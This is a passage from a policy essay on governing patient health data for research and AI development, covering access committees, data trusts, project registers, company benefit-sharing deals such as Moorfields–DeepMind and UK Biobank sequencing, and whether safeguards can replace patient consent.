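An access committee can refuse a project that most patients would object to, even if the data would be secure. Genomics England, the government-owned company that runs a national genome library, includes members of its participant panel on its access committee. NHS England's Advisory Group for Data, which has lay members, publishes its minutes so that outsiders can judge its work, including its refusal to support some Covid-19 projects.

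A committee judges applicants on what they say they will do. UK Biobank has an access committee, and the projects linked to the sale listings had passed its approval process. A few patients also cannot speak for everyone. *The European Health Data Space* (2026) reports interviews with 27 experts in 23 European countries, who had mixed views on involving citizens in governance. One warned that a rare-disease group and a cancer group would give "completely different answers". A data holder could reduce this problem by choosing some lay members at random, as courts choose juries.

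In a data trust, trustees control access to the data and have a legal duty to act in the interests of the people the data describe. Working examples in health are rare, and some bodies use the name loosely. INSIGHT, which supplies NHS eye scans to researchers, has a Data Trust Advisory Board with patient and public members, but the board advises and does not own or control the scans. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, gives its members a say in how it is run. Its users still decide individually whether to share their data with a project, so the cooperative has supplemented individual consent rather than replaced it.

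A complete public register discourages secret uses of data. UK Biobank publishes a summary of every approved project. OpenSAFELY goes further by publishing the code that researchers run on GP records, so that other experts can see what they did. According to medConfidential's complaint, NHS England's register did not list Foresight. A useful entry for a project that trains a model would name the company, the source of the records, the opt-outs applied and any product that later contains the model. Patients would still need a way to refuse future projects.

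### What companies give in return

A data holder can charge a fee, take a share of the profits, or ask for cheap access to the product. A fee is predictable, but if it only covers costs, the health system gains nothing when the product succeeds. The other arrangements can return more than a fee or nothing at all.

Moorfields, an NHS eye hospital in London, supplied scans to DeepMind for a model that detects eye disease. In return, DeepMind promised the hospital free use of the technology at all 30 of its sites for an initial five years. The promise had value only if the technology passed clinical trials and was approved. The University of Chicago's licence to use Google's models carried a similar risk.

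Several NHS trusts took shares in Sensyne Health, a company that analysed their patients' records, along with a claim on future income. The shares lost nearly all their value before the company left the London stock market in 2022. The arrangement would have created a conflict of interest even if the company had succeeded, because a trust that owns shares profits from approving the company's next request for data.

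UK Biobank asked for more data in return for access. Four drug companies paid half of the £200 million cost of sequencing its participants' genomes and got nine months of exclusive access, after which other approved researchers could use the results. This is the best of the three models for a research collection because the return did not depend on anyone's product. A hospital could ask the Dublin company for something similar, such as the tumour outlines its radiologists draw on the scans.

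#### Company involvement and public support

Support falls when companies are involved, as it did in Mackenzie's Mission, but answers also depend on how the question is worded. In *The One-Way Mirror* (Ipsos MORI, 2016), a British survey of about 2,000 adults for the Wellcome Trust, 61% preferred sharing data with companies to losing the benefits of the research, while 17% did not want companies to have even anonymised data under any circumstances.

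A better contract might persuade people who want the health system to get a fair return. Several of the European experts worried that drug companies would gain more than the public, and regretted that the EHDS does not require open access to what the companies develop. Only a contract that excludes their records will satisfy the 17%.

### Can safeguards replace consent?

The argument for replacing consent is that asking patients seems to add little protection if nobody can identify them or use the data to harm them, and a committee has approved the project. Asking also takes staff time and leaves gaps in the data. A committee that spends an hour on a proposal may well protect patients better than a form they sign in two minutes.

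This is a good argument against relying on consent alone, but it assumes that patients object only to being identified or harmed. A patient may also object to helping an insurer, a weapons manufacturer or a company she distrusts, and better encryption would not resolve that objection. One of the European experts called it "completely false" that anonymisation ends all risk. Others pointed out that anonymised data can still reveal information about a group and affect its members indirectly. For example, insurers might learn from a model that people from one district cost more to treat.

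Studies of public preferences support this reply. Grande, Mitra and colleagues (2013), in *Public Preferences About Secondary Uses of Electronic Health Information*, asked American adults to rate scenarios that varied the purpose, the user and the sensitivity of the data. Purpose affected their ratings most and sensitivity least. Participants in the English deliberation also worried about who would profit.

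UK Biobank's withdrawals also suggest that some people leave because of who uses their data, even when the data haven't been leaked. Reports about researchers in China using the data led to 166 withdrawals, though they may have raised fears about security as well, and reports about insurance companies led to 31. After the later sale listings, 158 participants had confirmed their withdrawal by 22 May 2026, and 109 were undecided. All these numbers are tiny in a cohort of half a million.

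Good safeguards justify including patients who have not stated a choice, because they limit the potential harm to them. They are a much weaker reason for using the data of patients who have refused. medConfidential's rule is "Use the data of those who want it used", which taken literally would require an opt-in. Letting patients opt out of the use of pseudonymised data in secure environments would meet most of the objection, and at refusal rates near England's it would have little effect on most projects.
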